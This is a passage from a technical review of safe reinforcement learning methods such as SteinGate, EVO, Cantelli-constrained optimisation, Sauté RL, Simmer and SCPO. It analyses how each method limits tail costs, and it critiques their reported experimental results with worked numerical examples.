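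Chemingui and colleagues trained SteinGate and its competitors for 10 million steps with six random seeds per task. OmniSafe's *On-Policy Algorithms* lists defaults of 20,000 steps per update and 500 updates. With eight copies of the environment running in parallel, each copy contributes 2,500 steps per update. Each copy therefore completes two 1,000-step episodes in the goal-reaching tasks and five 500-step episodes in the circle tasks, so the gate tests 16 episodes at a time in the former and 40 in the latter.

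The main comparison includes CPO and three methods that aim for stricter safety. EVO, from *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), fits a statistical model to the highest costs. Sauté RL adds the remaining budget to the agent's state, and Simmer does the same and varies the budget during training.

The table gives two scores for the last 20% of training. The number before the slash is the share of episodes within budget, which the paper calls tail feasibility. The number after it is the average return, or total reward, of those episodes.

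| Task | CPO | EVO | Sauté | Simmer | SteinGate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 0.258 / 19.21 | 0.988 / 3.68 | 0.563 / 14.26 | 0.858 / 12.33 | 0.987 / 9.77 |
| CarGoal1 | 0.257 / 22.86 | 0.997 / 3.23 | 0.575 / 17.54 | 0.698 / 15.62 | 0.998 / 12.65 |
| PointCircle1 | 0.775 / 47.16 | 0.990 / 44.27 | 0.992 / 41.25 | 0.915 / 40.80 | 0.992 / 46.15 |
| CarCircle1 | 0.578 / 18.24 | 0.995 / 15.64 | 0.998 / 14.31 | 0.977 / 14.51 | 0.997 / 16.77 |

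In the circle tasks, SteinGate stayed within budget almost all the time, with returns 2% below CPO's on PointCircle1 and 8% below on CarCircle1. Safety reduced return much more in the goal tasks, where SteinGate's returns were 49% and 45% below CPO's. EVO was about as safe there, but its return was roughly a third of SteinGate's on PointGoal1 and a quarter on CarGoal1.

According to the paper, SteinGate consistently achieved higher returns within budget than Sauté and Simmer, but the table supports this only for the circle tasks. In both goal tasks, Sauté and Simmer had higher returns in the episodes that stayed within budget, though fewer of their episodes did.

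Multiplying the two scores gives the average return if every over-budget episode counts as zero. By this measure, SteinGate comes first on three of the four tasks. On PointGoal1, Simmer leads with 10.6, compared with 9.6 for SteinGate, 8.0 for Sauté, 5.0 for CPO and 3.6 for EVO. How heavily to penalise a violation is a judgement about the application, and a heavier penalty would favour SteinGate.

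EVO may also have been at a disadvantage because its released code left nine settings undocumented. Chemingui and colleagues took some from the EVO paper and chose others after a limited search. They describe EVO as overly conservative, but different settings could have given it a better balance between reward and safety.

On four speed-limit tasks, SteinGate quickly brought costs within the limit while maintaining competitive speeds. CPO's costs oscillated widely, particularly with the Ant and HalfCheetah robots. EVO was safe but earned less reward, most clearly with the Humanoid.

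In the navigation tasks, two variants of CPO both had higher costs than SteinGate. Because SteinGate is built on CPO, Chemingui and colleagues attribute the improvement to the gate. This is plausible, but the comparison doesn't show whether the improvement comes from the Stein discrepancy or would come from any strict gate. If the default settings work as calculated above, a gate that counts episodes above the budget and above half the budget would make essentially the same decisions. Running CPO with such a gate would test whether the Stein discrepancy contributes to the improvement.

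### Changing the settings

Three further experiments varied one setting at a time. On PointGoal1, mean costs settled below the limit when it was 25 or 40 but fluctuated around it when it was 10. Under the calculated rule, a policy with a mean cost close to its limit would almost always fail the gate, because some episodes would exceed the limit or too many would exceed half of it. Training at a limit of 10 would then consist mostly of recovery updates. The published results include costs and returns but not how often the gate was open, which would show whether this happened.

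Replacing Beta(2,5) with Beta(1,10), which is concentrated at lower costs, gave similar costs but less reward. Chemingui and colleagues conclude that a more conservative reference produces a more conservative policy. A more specific explanation is that the reference risk falls from 0.113 to about 0.001, and under the default rule the guard applies only if the batch's risk is no higher than the reference risk. In a batch of 16, a single episode with a cost well above half the budget now prevents the guard from applying.

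But the lower reference risk also allows the certificate itself to pass in some cases, so a reference that looks more cautious can let through the kind of episode that the method is meant to catch. Suppose a batch has fifteen zero-cost episodes and one that costs 1,000. The interior is empty, so the interior discrepancy is zero and the certificate is about 0.001 + 1/16 = 0.064. This is below the threshold of 0.10, so the gate opens. With Beta(2,5), the same batch closes the gate.

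The third experiment, mentioned earlier, compared batch sizes on CarGoal1. The largest batch, 32 episodes, produced slightly more conservative policies. This is consistent with a gate that closes if any episode exceeds the budget. For such a gate to be open half the time, at most 8.3% of episodes can exceed the budget with batches of 8, and at most 2.1% with batches of 32.

Batch size also changed the number of updates. A batch of 32 full-length episodes takes at least 32,000 steps, so a run of 10 million steps allows at most 312 updates, compared with up to 1,250 for batches of 8. Chemingui and colleagues acknowledge this confound. The policies trained with batches of 32 may be more cautious partly because they had fewer reward updates.

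### What the scores count

Chemingui and colleagues say in their abstract that SteinGate reduces both the frequency and the severity of violations during training. The main scores measure only frequency: episodes with costs of 26 and 1,000 each count as one violation, and neither contributes to the average return. The training curves show mean cost, which combines frequency and severity.

On these tasks, a policy's mean cost can be low even when its worst episodes have very high costs. Tetteh and Fleming evaluated CPO policies on PointGoal1 and found a mean cost of 19, which is within the budget, but the worst tenth of episodes averaged 139. Measuring the average cost of SteinGate's worst tenth of episodes would show whether its remaining violations are mild or severe.

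The published shares may be shares of updates rather than of single episodes. The last 20% of training contains 100 updates per run, or 600 over six seeds. If the researchers recorded one average cost per update and counted how many were within budget, every share would be a multiple of 1/600. Rounded to three decimals, such a number can't end in 1, 4, 6 or 9, and none of the 20 published shares does. If the final digits were random, the chance of this would be about 1 in 27,000.

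This is only suggestive, but it fits how OmniSafe logs results. Its logger records the mean episode cost for each update, and adds the minimum and maximum only on request. SteinGate's 0.987 on PointGoal1 would then mean the logged mean cost was within budget after 592 of 600 updates.

On that reading, the comparison measures compliance with a batch-level limit, although the paper defines the score as a share of episodes. A batch of 16 episodes with a mean cost of 25 can include one episode that costs 400. The high scores would imply that episodes costing more than 400 are very rare, because one would push its batch's average over the budget. But they would give little information about how often episodes cost 50, 100 or 200.

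## Constraints on the worst episodes: CVaR, Cantelli and extreme-value methods

SteinGate's gate counts over-budget episodes but doesn't measure how far they exceed the budget. Other algorithms limit a statistic of the tail of the episode-cost distribution, such as CVaR or a high percentile.

In practice, few episodes in a batch belong to the tail. The worst tenth of 16 episodes is only one or two, so an algorithm needs either a much larger batch or another source of information about high costs.

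### What a small batch reveals about the tail

The earlier policy, which costs 1,000 in 1% of its episodes and nothing in the rest, has a true CVaR of 100 at level 0.1. The direct estimate from 16 episodes averages the worst 1.6, giving the second-worst a weight of 0.6. The estimate is zero in the 85% of batches without a costly episode, 625 in batches with one, and 1,000 in batches with two or more. The estimates average about 97, close to the true value, but no single batch gives an estimate near 100.

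A smaller tail fraction makes this worse. Hou and colleagues point out that gradients estimated from the worst fraction a of episodes can become noisier in proportion to 1/a. Their own evaluation has the same problem, because they run each trained policy for 20 episodes and report the average cost of the worst 5%, which is a single episode.

### Cantelli's inequality: using every episode

A chance constraint, P(C > d) ≤ p, gives an algorithm little to learn from while violations are rare. The obvious signal is 1 for an episode that exceeds the budget and 0 otherwise, so the agent has to exceed the budget before it learns anything about safety. Tangri and Calliess (2026) instead use Cantelli's inequality to limit a combination of the mean and standard deviation of C. They first titled their paper *Value-at-Risk Constrained Policy Optimization* and later renamed it *Cantelli Constrained Policy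 Optimization*.

Let μ and σ be the mean and standard deviation of C, and take any t > 0 and u ≥ 0. If C − μ ≥ t, then (C − μ + u)² ≥ (t + u)². The mean of (C − μ + u)² is σ² + u², so Markov's inequality gives

P(C − μ ≥ t) ≤ (σ² + u²)/(t + u)².

The right side is smallest at u = σ²/t, where it equals σ²/(σ² + t²). This is Cantelli's inequality. Setting t = d − μ and requiring the bound to be at most p leads to

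μ + σ × √((1 − p)/p) ≤ d.

A policy that meets this condition exceeds the budget in at most a share p of its episodes, whatever the shape of its cost distribution. It also meets the CVaR constraint at a = p. The difference CVaR(a) − μ is 1/a times the covariance between C and an indicator that marks the worst fraction a of episodes. A covariance is at most the product of the two standard deviations, here σ and √(a(1 − a)), so

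CVaR(a) ≤ μ + σ × √((1 − a)/a).

For the 90/10 policy, μ is 10 and σ is 30. At p = 0.1 the multiplier is 3, so the left side of the condition is 10 + 3 × 30 = 100, and the policy fails at a budget of 25. Yet exactly 10% of its episodes exceed the budget, which the chance constraint allows. The policy fails because the condition has to cover every distribution with the same mean and standard deviation, and some of those exceed the budget more often.

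This caution grows as p shrinks, with the multiplier rising from 4.4 at p = 0.05 to 9.9 at p = 0.01. With a mean cost of 15 and p = 0.05, the condition allows a standard deviation of at most 2.3, whereas a normally distributed cost could have a standard deviation of 6.1 and still meet the chance constraint.

### Putting the variance into CPO

CPO predicts changes in quantities that add up over the steps of an episode, but the variance does not add up this way. Tangri and Calliess therefore add the running cost to the state, as the SteinGate proof does. When a step costing c raises the running cost from y to y + c, the square of the running cost rises by c² + 2yc, so a unit of cost adds more when the running cost is already high. For example, step costs of 1, 3 and 2 give increases of 1, 15 and 20, which add up to 6² = 36. CPO can treat these increases as an ordinary cost and predict the mean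 of C².

The variance also contains μ², the square of a mean. No cost per step can represent it, because it depends on pairs of independent episodes. The algorithm approximates it by squaring CPO's predicted mean. It then applies the squared form of the condition,

B = ((1 − p)/p) × σ² − (d − μ)² ≤ 0.

This form works only while the mean μ is below the budget d. Above the budget, raising μ makes (d − μ)² larger and B smaller, so a more dangerous policy could appear safer. In the paper's first version, the algorithm goes back to CPO's mean constraint whenever μ reaches d.

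The guarantee extends CPO's. For costs discounted by γ, let ε be the largest change in expected cost from one action of the new policy, in any state and at any running cost, and let ε₂ be the same quantity for squared cost. The revised paper proves that

B(π_{k+1}) ≤ (√(2δ) γ/(1 − γ)²) × [((1 − p)/p) × ε₂ + 2dε + (2ε/p) × (μ + ε/(1 − γ))],

where δ is the size of the trust region and μ is the current policy's mean cost. The factor in front is the same as CPO's, about 1,400 at δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99. With ε = 0.7, μ = 10, d = 25 and p = 0.1, the bound is already 1.6 million without the ε₂ term. If no step costs more than 1, B cannot exceed 22,500 for any policy, so this bound, like CPO's, excludes nothing.

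### How much the extra episodes help

Tangri and Calliess compare estimators by the number of episodes in a batch that contribute to the estimate. If a share f of episodes incurs any cost at all, the expected numbers in a batch of N are:

| Estimate | Episodes that contribute | Expected number | Example: N = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share over budget | Over-budget episodes | N × P(C > d) | 0.16 |
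| CVaR at a | The worst fraction a | N × a | 1.6 |
| Mean and variance | All with nonzero cost | N × f | 12.8 |

In the example, 1% of episodes exceed the budget, a is 0.1, and 80% of episodes incur some cost. Under the paper's assumptions, the relative variance of each estimate is inversely proportional to the number in the third column, up to constant factors.

Those constants can be large. Suppose a policy costs 5 in 99% of its episodes and 1,000 in the remaining 1%, and the designer allows only 0.5% of episodes over budget. Although every episode contributes to the mean and variance, 85% of batches of 16 contain only costs of 5. The standard deviation in those batches is zero, so the policy passes at any p. The method is most useful when costs vary enough across ordinary episodes to reveal the risk before a violation occurs, which they do not when all cost comes from a rare accident.

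### The experiments with Cantelli's condition

One test environment, IcyLake, is a 4 × 4 grid with two kinds of tile. Deep snow always costs 2. Ice costs 0.5, with a 10% chance of a slip that adds 10, so its mean cost is only 1.5. The task is to reach a goal while keeping the 95th percentile of episode cost below 15.

A path over six ice tiles has a mean cost of 9, while a path over six snow tiles has a mean cost of 12. But in about 11% of episodes the agent slips at least twice on the ice, and the cost is then 23 or more. In the experiments, agents trained with PPO and CPO took the shortest path, which includes ice. CPPO, which combines PPO with a CVaR constraint and a Lagrange multiplier, met the limit on average but still had violations. Only the agent trained with the Cantelli method switched entirely to snow.

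In the other environment, EcoAnt, a four-legged robot has to run fast without draining its battery while random noise disturbs its movements. The constraint allowed at most a 10% probability of draining the battery. With a battery of 500 units, large enough for the untrained robot to start within the limit, the Cantelli method had no violations during training, unlike CPO and CPPO. With 50 units, all methods started unsafe, and only the Cantelli method controlled battery use while performing competitively.

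The abstract of the first version describes this as "zero constraint violations during training in feasible environments". The evidence comes from one simulated robot and five training runs per method. The constraint also allows the algorithm to drain the battery in 10% of episodes, so an algorithm that never does so is more cautious than required.

Part of the advantage over CPO may also come from a more informative cost signal. CPO received a cost only when the battery ran out, whereas the Cantelli method and CPPO received the energy used at every step as a cost. Energy use rises gradually, so a robot can learn to save energy without ever running out.

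### TRC: assuming a normal distribution

Limiting the mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation was not new. Kim and Oh (2022), in *TRC*, had put a CVaR constraint into a CPO-style trust region by assuming that discounted episode cost follows a normal distribution. CVaR then has an exact formula,

CVaR(a) = μ + σ × φ(z)/a,

where φ is the standard normal density and z is the point below which a share a of the standard normal distribution lies. At a = 0.1, the multiplier of σ is 1.75, compared with 3 in Cantelli's condition.

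The table shows the results of both formulas for five policies, with p = a = 0.1 and exact values for the mean and standard deviation. A policy passes a test if that formula's result is at most 25.

| Episode cost | True CVaR | Normal formula | Cantelli's condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Normal, mean 15, standard deviation 5 | 24 | 24 | 30 |
| 35 in 10% of episodes, otherwise 0 | 35 | 22 | 35 |
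| 100 in 10% of episodes, otherwise 0 | 100 | 63 | 100 |
| 1,000 in 1% of episodes, otherwise 0 | 100 | 185 | 308 |

The normal formula can overestimate or underestimate CVaR. It accepts the policy with occasional costs of 35, even though that policy's true CVaR is 40% over the budget. Cantelli's condition never underestimates CVaR, but it rejects the policy with normally distributed costs, whose CVaR is within the budget.

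To apply the formula to the next policy, Kim and Oh derive an upper bound on its CVaR from the predicted mean and mean square of the cost. The bound includes an error term proportional to the largest total variation in any state. They drop this term to allow larger steps, as Achiam and colleagues did in CPO, so the bound is not guaranteed to hold for the practical update.

The TRC experiments used Safety Gym's goal-reaching task with three robots and CVaR limits from 0.025 to 0.125 hazard violations per step. TRC's final CVaR was between 0.016 and 0.019, and CPO's was between 0.041 and 0.058. These figures come from a formula that assumes a normal distribution, not from the worst episodes, so the evaluation would not reveal whether that assumption failed.

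A trial with a real mobile robot measured collisions directly. TRC had none in ten episodes and CPO had four. WCSAC, which uses the same normal-distribution formula with a Lagrange multiplier, also had none, but its reward was −0.6 against TRC's 12.5. With no collisions in ten episodes, the 95% upper confidence limit on the collision rate is still 26%.

Two other methods in the simulations estimated CVaR from sampled episodes. Their costs fluctuated widely and their scores stayed low, which Kim and Oh attribute to the variance of the CVaR estimates. Both methods also used Lagrange multipliers, which can cause oscillations on their own.

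A follow-up paper, *Trust Region-Based Safe Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Constraints* (Kim, Lee and Oh, 2023), calls the same formula a "mean-std constraint", which is a more accurate name when costs are not normal. The new method estimates the formula with distributional critics, networks that predict a set of quantiles of future cost instead of only its mean. Kim and colleagues train these critics on several steps at a time, because training on single steps can bias the estimates and make policies too cautious or too risky. On Safety Gym tasks, the method had 1.78 times fewer violations than the second-best method.

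### EVO: fitting a curve to high costs

A chance constraint is equivalent to a limit on a quantile, because at most a share p of episodes exceeds d exactly when the 1 − p quantile of cost is at most d. QCPO (2022) constrains this quantile using an approximate policy gradient. EVO, from *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (ICML 2025), adds a model of the tail.

The model comes from extreme value theory. For many distributions, the amount by which a value exceeds a high threshold approximately follows a *generalised Pareto distribution*:

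P(excess > x) = (1 + ξx/s)^(−1/ξ).

The scale s sets the typical size of an excess, and the shape ξ sets how quickly very large ones become rarer. EVO uses the mean cost as its threshold and fits s and ξ to the episodes above it. If K of N episodes cost more than the mean, the fitted curve places a share p of all episodes above mean + z, where

z = (s/ξ) × [(K/(pN))^ξ − 1].

The constraint is then

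predicted mean cost + z ≤ d,

which is CPO's constraint with a margin that depends on the tail. Suppose 8 of 20 episodes cost more than the mean, s is 10 and ξ is 0.2. For p = 0.1, z is 16, so the mean has to stay below 9. For p = 0.02, z is 41 and no policy with this tail can satisfy a budget of 25. The direct estimate cannot distinguish a 2% tail from a 5% tail in 20 episodes, whereas the fitted curve extrapolates beyond the highest cost observed.

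Extrapolation requires an accurate curve. The theory holds in the limit of a high threshold, but raising the threshold leaves fewer episodes to fit. EVO sets the threshold at the mean, which provides more data but risks fitting the curve to ordinary costs. *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* notes that the fit can be poor when extreme costs are not clearly separate from normal ones. In the tests shown, though, the fitted curve matched the tails better than a normal distribution did.

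Outside constrained reinforcement learning, *Catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning with extreme-value-theory-based policy gradients* (2024) estimates CVaR with the same kind of curve. In simulations that included hedging financial options, this approach could outperform methods that use only observed costs, which did poorly when tail data were scarce. Its gradient method suits only policies with few parameters.

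### Why EVO reuses old samples

As training makes a policy safer, high costs become rarer, so each one has more influence on the fitted curve. EVO therefore stores samples from earlier policies and multiplies each recorded cost by the ratio of the action's probability under the current policy to its probability under the old one. Without the stored samples, the fitted curve varied more. EVO also replays samples with extreme rewards or costs more often.

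The correction is questionable for estimating a tail. Multiplying costs by probability ratios gives the right mean, but it changes the size of each cost instead of its weight in the distribution. If the current policy is half as likely to take an action that led to a cost of 100, the tail is fitted to a cost of 50, although the same outcome would still have a cost of 100.

According to a theorem in the paper, EVO's quantile estimate has a lower variance than an estimate from quantile regression. In the example with 8 of 20 episodes above the mean and p = 0.1, the formulas imply a variance one third as large. But they assume that both estimates use the same number of samples, whereas only the 8 episodes above the mean are used to fit EVO's curve. After adjusting for this, EVO's variance is only about 17% lower, unless stored samples make up for the missing episodes.

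### EVO's safety claims and results

The theorem behind the abstract's claim of "strict constraint satisfaction at a zero-violation quantile level" concerns the mean cost. It subtracts z from CPO's bound on the next policy's mean cost, so the mean stays within budget if z is at least CPO's error term, which is about 1,400ε at the same settings as before. No policy can satisfy the constraint if z exceeds the budget, so the guarantee at d = 25 needs ε to be below about 0.018.

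The experiments covered eight tasks, with six runs of 10 million steps each and a cost budget of 25. The cost curves plot averages, so the paper's "zero constraint violations" means that average cost stayed below 25, after an initial unsafe phase in the navigation tasks.

A separate score divides average return by the share of episodes over budget, plus a small constant, so it doesn't reflect how far those episodes exceed the budget. On each task, the five algorithms' scores add up to about 1, so the average is about 0.2. EVO scored highest on seven of the eight tasks. Its lead was widest on the goal tasks, with 0.275 on PointGoal1 against 0.192 for Sauté RL and 0.175 for CPO, and 0.267 on CarGoal1 against 0.212 for Simmer. On the four speed-limit tasks, it was within 0.005 of the best competitor.

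EVO needed only small samples for its fit to satisfy the constraint. Ten samples were enough on PointCircle1, and PointGoal1 took more than 20. Replacing the fitted margin with a constant one also satisfied the constraint but reduced return, which suggests that adapting the margin avoids some unnecessary caution. Even so, EVO's caution can greatly reduce its return. In the SteinGate comparison, its return on PointGoal1 was less than a fifth of CPO's, although its developers describe its returns as comparable to CPO's.

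### BCPPO: disagreement between critics

BCPPO constrains the mean cost rather than estimating the tail. It uses a PID-controlled multiplier and discourages actions whose expected cost is uncertain. Hou and colleagues train five cost critics from different starting weights, each on a random 80% of the samples. The standard deviation of the critics' predictions for an action measures how much those predictions differ.

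To turn the critics' disagreement into a penalty, they use Louis Bachelier's 1900 formula for the average amount by which a normal variable exceeds a threshold. They set the threshold at the critics' average prediction plus a fixed multiple of the disagreement, so the average prediction cancels out. At the default settings, the penalty is 0.0145 times the disagreement, which is then multiplied by a further weight of 0.15.

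Each critic predicts a mean, so disagreement among the critics reflects gaps in the data and instability in training, not the spread of outcomes. If an action leads to a cost of 1,000 with probability 1%, well-trained critics all predict 10 and the penalty is close to zero. A harmless action that the agent has rarely tried can receive a larger penalty. For this reason, Hou and colleagues write that the penalty is "neither a tail-event probability nor a guaranteed error bound".

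Disagreement among the critics detects missing data. When one region of the training data was removed and the critics were retrained, their disagreement identified that region better than when the same amount of data was removed elsewhere. This could help with dangers the agent has seldom encountered, but not with familiar actions that occasionally go badly wrong.

The main experiments compared seven methods on five tasks, with five runs of each method on each task. The cost was artificial, combining a small penalty for large actions with an occasional spike. Of the 175 final policies, 18 met the budget on average but exceeded it in their worst evaluation episode.

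BCPPO had at least as high an average return and at least as low an average CVaR as its competitor in 13 of 30 comparisons. In the other 17, it was better on one measure and worse on the other. On the Hopper robot, for instance, its CVaR was 0.013 per step against 0.099 for PPO-Lagrangian, but its return was 773 against 3,498. On Goal1, a version of CPPO that estimates the tail from sampled episodes had almost the same return as BCPPO and less than a third of BCPPO's CVaR, though results varied widely between runs.

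Removing the penalty did not consistently raise tail costs, so the penalty cannot explain all of these results. It also affects the policy only when the mean constraint does, because the Lagrange multiplier multiplies both the penalty and the ordinary cost. Once the multiplier falls to zero, the policy update depends only on reward, however much the critics disagree. On the Ant robot, the multiplier was above zero in 0.1% of the logged updates.

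## A budget inside every episode: Sauté RL and state-wise constraints

CVaR and chance constraints limit a statistic computed over many episodes. To hold each episode to its own budget, a designer can instead show the agent how much of the budget is left and penalise it for exceeding the budget. *Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) takes this idea from control theory and implements it as a wrapper around the simulator, so existing reinforcement-learning algorithms need almost no changes to use it.

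The wrapper adds one number to the state, the unspent share of the budget z. It also replaces the reward with a fixed penalty n while z is negative:

z_0 = 1 and z_{t+1} = z_t − c_t/d

reward at step t = r_t if z_t ≥ 0, and −n if z_t < 0

With a budget of 25, each unit of cost lowers z by 0.04. Costs are never negative, so z never rises, and an episode is within budget exactly when z is at least zero at the end. Unspent budget does not transfer between episodes, so an episode that costs 50 incurs the penalty even if the next one costs nothing.

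### Why a large penalty enforces the budget

Suppose each step earns a reward between 0 and 1, an episode has H steps, and at least one policy always stays within budget. That policy earns at least 0. Now take a policy that incurs the penalty in a share p of its episodes. Each of those episodes has at least one penalised step, so the policy's mean modified reward is at most H − pn. The optimal policy does at least as well as the safe one, so for the optimal policy H − pn ≥ 0, and

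p ≤ H/n.

For 1,000-step episodes, a penalty of 100,000 therefore limits over-budget episodes to 1%, and the limit approaches zero as n grows. (A violation on the very last step escapes, because the penalty starts one step later.)

With an infinite penalty, any policy whose expected total is finite stays within budget with probability one. Sootla and colleagues prove that an optimal policy of this kind also solves the original almost-sure problem. For finite penalties, they prove that the optimal policy needs only the current state and z, and that its value converges to that of the infinite-penalty problem, but they warn that the policies may not converge in some settings.

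With a finite penalty, the optimal policy may still risk a violation if the reward outweighs the expected penalty. If a shortcut earns 1 unit of reward and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing penalties that total 2,000, the expected loss is 0.2 and the optimal policy takes the shortcut. Raising the penalty n helps in theory, but it can make a trained network worse. On a double-pendulum task with rewards between 0 and 1 per step, raising n from 0 to 100 reduced the number of episodes with unusually high costs. The number partly rose again at 10,000 and 100,000. The differences were small, and Sootla and colleagues attribute the increase to numerical problems in training.

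### One episode with a budget of 25

Suppose a robot passes three hazard zones on its way to a goal. It can drive through a zone, which earns one extra unit of reward and costs 5 or 15 with equal probability, or take a detour that costs nothing. If the penalty is large, the optimal policy drives through only when it could afford the worse outcome, which requires z to be at least 15/25 = 0.6. One episode might go like this:

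| Zone | z on arrival | Choice | Cost | z afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | Drive through | 5 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.8 | Drive through | 15 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.2 | Detour | 0 | 0.2 |

If the first zone had cost 15, z would have fallen to 0.4, and the robot would have taken both remaining detours. If the first two zones had cost 5 each, it could have driven through all three, for a total cost of at most 25.

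A policy that does not observe z can't distinguish a first crossing that uses little of the budget from one that uses a lot. To always stay within budget, it can drive through only one zone, because two can use 30. Under a mean constraint, it can drive through the first two zones every time and the third half the time.

| Policy | Mean zones driven through | Mean cost | Episodes over budget |
|---|---|---|---|
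| Observes z, always within budget | 1.75 | 17.5 | 0% |
| Does not observe z, always within budget | 1 | 10 | 0% |
| Does not observe z, mean constraint | 2.5 | 25 | 37.5% |

Experiments on the double pendulum show the same effect. Without z in its input, but with the penalty still in place, the policy incurred much lower costs and performed much worse because it left part of its budget unused. Removing z made little difference on a simpler pendulum task because every episode started from nearly the same position, so z was similar at the same time step in every episode.

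### What the trained policies did

Sootla and colleagues added the wrapper to three standard algorithms, PPO, TRPO and SAC, and tested each trained policy on 100 episodes. On the simpler pendulum task, all three stayed within budget in every test episode, whereas CPO and the Lagrangian versions sometimes exceeded it. The paper describes these policies as safe "with probability 1", but 100 episodes without a violation only show, with 95% confidence, that the violation rate is below 3%.

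The double pendulum shows that a mean constraint can fail even when the physics is deterministic. CPO and Lagrangian TRPO learned to pursue reward from some starting positions and safety from others. Their average cost met the limit, but costs varied widely between episodes. The wrapper applies the same budget from every starting position.

On Safety Gym's navigation tasks, Sauté RL still exceeded the budget in a few episodes, while CPO and Lagrangian TRPO exceeded it regularly. A CVaR constraint on the worst 1% of episodes came closer to staying within budget, but it failed on a robot-arm task and could still leave many high-cost episodes. In the SteinGate comparison, Sauté RL kept 56% to over 99% of episodes within budget, depending on the task.

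Another weakness of the penalty is that it discourages violations without limiting their size. Once z is negative, every action earns −n, regardless of its cost. An agent that exceeds its budget at step 100 therefore has no incentive to avoid hazards for the remaining 900 steps, and episodes with total costs of 26 and 900 can earn the same modified reward. A designer could fix this by making the penalty grow with further cost.

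Putting the budget in the state lets one policy work for several budgets. In the experiments, a policy trained on budgets drawn at random from 5 to 100 kept to budgets of 40 and 80 more reliably than policies trained only at 60.

### Simmer: raising the budget during training

Sauté RL does not prevent violations during training, since the agent has to exceed its safety budget before it learns about the penalty. In *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration*, Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) observed that training with a smaller budget usually produces a smaller burst of cost at the start. Their method, Simmer, therefore starts with a strict budget and raises it towards the target.

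One version follows a planned schedule and corrects it with a proportional-integral controller. If d_ref is the planned budget and Ĉ the measured cost, the controller computes the error e = d_ref − Ĉ and updates the budget by

d ← d + K_P × e + K_I × (sum of recent errors),

with a cap on the size of each change. With the published settings of 0.01 and 0.005, a first batch with a cost of 35 against a plan of 15 lowers the next budget by 0.3. The other version uses Q-learning, a basic reinforcement-learning method, to decide whether to raise, keep or lower the budget after each batch.

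For an almost-sure constraint, Ĉ is the highest cost in the batch rather than the mean. Simmer combines a budget in every episode with a batch-level check on the worst episode. This prevents low-cost episodes from diluting a high-cost one, but a high-cost episode outside the batch still can't affect the schedule.

On the pendulum, both versions had far fewer over-budget episodes during training than Sauté PPO, apart from an initial burst. The controller did better in these runs, but it needs a sensible schedule in advance. The Safety Gym experiments raised the budget from 10 to 25 in steps of 5 and combined this schedule with a PID-controlled multiplier. Returns were similar to those with the multiplier alone, and costs during training were generally lower. The schedule uses more samples because the agent effectively learns a series of policies.

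Observing z can also help under a mean constraint. Lagrangian PPO had trouble converging on the pendulum without z, but with z in the state, its mean cost almost never exceeded the limit. Sootla and colleagues suggest this is because z shows the agent its distance to a violation at every step, while an agent without z learns of a violation only after the episode.

### SCPO: limiting the worst step

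Some harms need a limit at every step rather than a budget for the whole episode. For example, a self-driving car must avoid collisions at every moment, and an hour of careful driving does not make up for a crash. A *state-wise constraint* requires the cost of every step to be at most some limit w.

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization*, replace these many constraints with one on the highest step cost in the episode. Their algorithm, SCPO, introduced the running-maximum technique described earlier. With M as the highest step cost so far, the increases that count as cost are

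D_t = max(c_t − M_t, 0) and M_{t+1} = M_t + D_t.

Each update must then satisfy

E[max c] + Σ E[A_D] + 2(H + 1) ε_D √(δ/2) ≤ w.

The first term is the current policy's expected maximum. The second is the predicted change, where A_D is the advantage computed from the increases. The third is the worst-case error. ε_D is the largest expected effect of one action from the new policy, and δ limits the KL divergence summed over the episode.

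If an update meets this condition with exact values, the next policy's expected maximum is at most w. CPO's practical update leaves out the error term, so its guarantee allows the policy to exceed its cost limit. SCPO's condition includes the term, which makes it hard to meet. For 1,000 steps and δ = 0.01, the error term is about 142ε_D. If no step costs more than 1, the condition allows a positive predicted maximum only when ε_D is below 0.007.

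The guarantee is still an average over episodes, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge. When each step's cost is either 0 or 1, the expected maximum is the probability that an episode contains at least one unsafe step, so SCPO enforces a chance constraint. With w = 0.05, one episode in twenty may contain any number of unsafe steps. On the other hand, long stays in a danger zone inflate mean cost but not the expected maximum.

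The SCPO experiments cover 14 combinations of robots and obstacles, with robots ranging from a point mass to a drone and a ten-joint walker. The cost limit w was zero for all constrained algorithms. In the results reported in detail, SCPO brought average cost close to zero without losing reward, while CPO, Lagrangian TRPO and the other safe methods did not. At w = 0, however, the guarantee applies only to updates that remove all cost, so these results support the practical algorithm rather than the theorem.

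SCPO's critic is difficult to train because most of its targets are zero. The maximum cost so far stops increasing after the highest-cost step of an episode. The researchers discarded enough zero targets to leave equal numbers of zero and nonzero ones. In a drone task, this raised reward and brought cost close to zero.

### ASCPO: adding the variance

A low expected maximum can hide rare, very costly steps. The follow-up algorithm, Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization (ASCPO), therefore limits

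E + kV ≤ w,

where E and V are the mean and variance of the episode's highest step cost. Cantelli's inequality with a margin of kV gives

P(max c > E + kV) ≤ V/(V + k²V²) = 1/(1 + k²V).

If every policy's variance V is at least ψ, then in at least a fraction 1 − 1/(1 + k²ψ) of episodes, no step has a cost above E + kV, where E is the mean. ASCPO replaces the next policy's unknown E and V with upper bounds. If those bounds hold and E + kV computed from them is at most w, at least that fraction of the next policy's episodes satisfies the state-wise limit.

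The confidence depends on ψ because ASCPO adds a multiple of the variance, whereas Tangri and Calliess add a multiple of the standard deviation. Suppose a policy has a maximum step cost of 1 in 1% of episodes and 0 in the rest, so its variance is about 0.01. If ψ is also 0.01, 95% confidence requires k to be about 44, and the left side of the constraint is about 0.44. If a more consistent policy makes ψ a hundred times smaller, k has to be ten times larger, and the left side for the first policy rises to about 4.4, which is more than any step can cost. At a fixed k, the guaranteed confidence therefore falls as policies become more predictable. Zhao and colleagues nevertheless report that ASCPO handled state-wise constraints much better than existing methods on robot locomotion tasks.

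### Learning from labels on whole episodes

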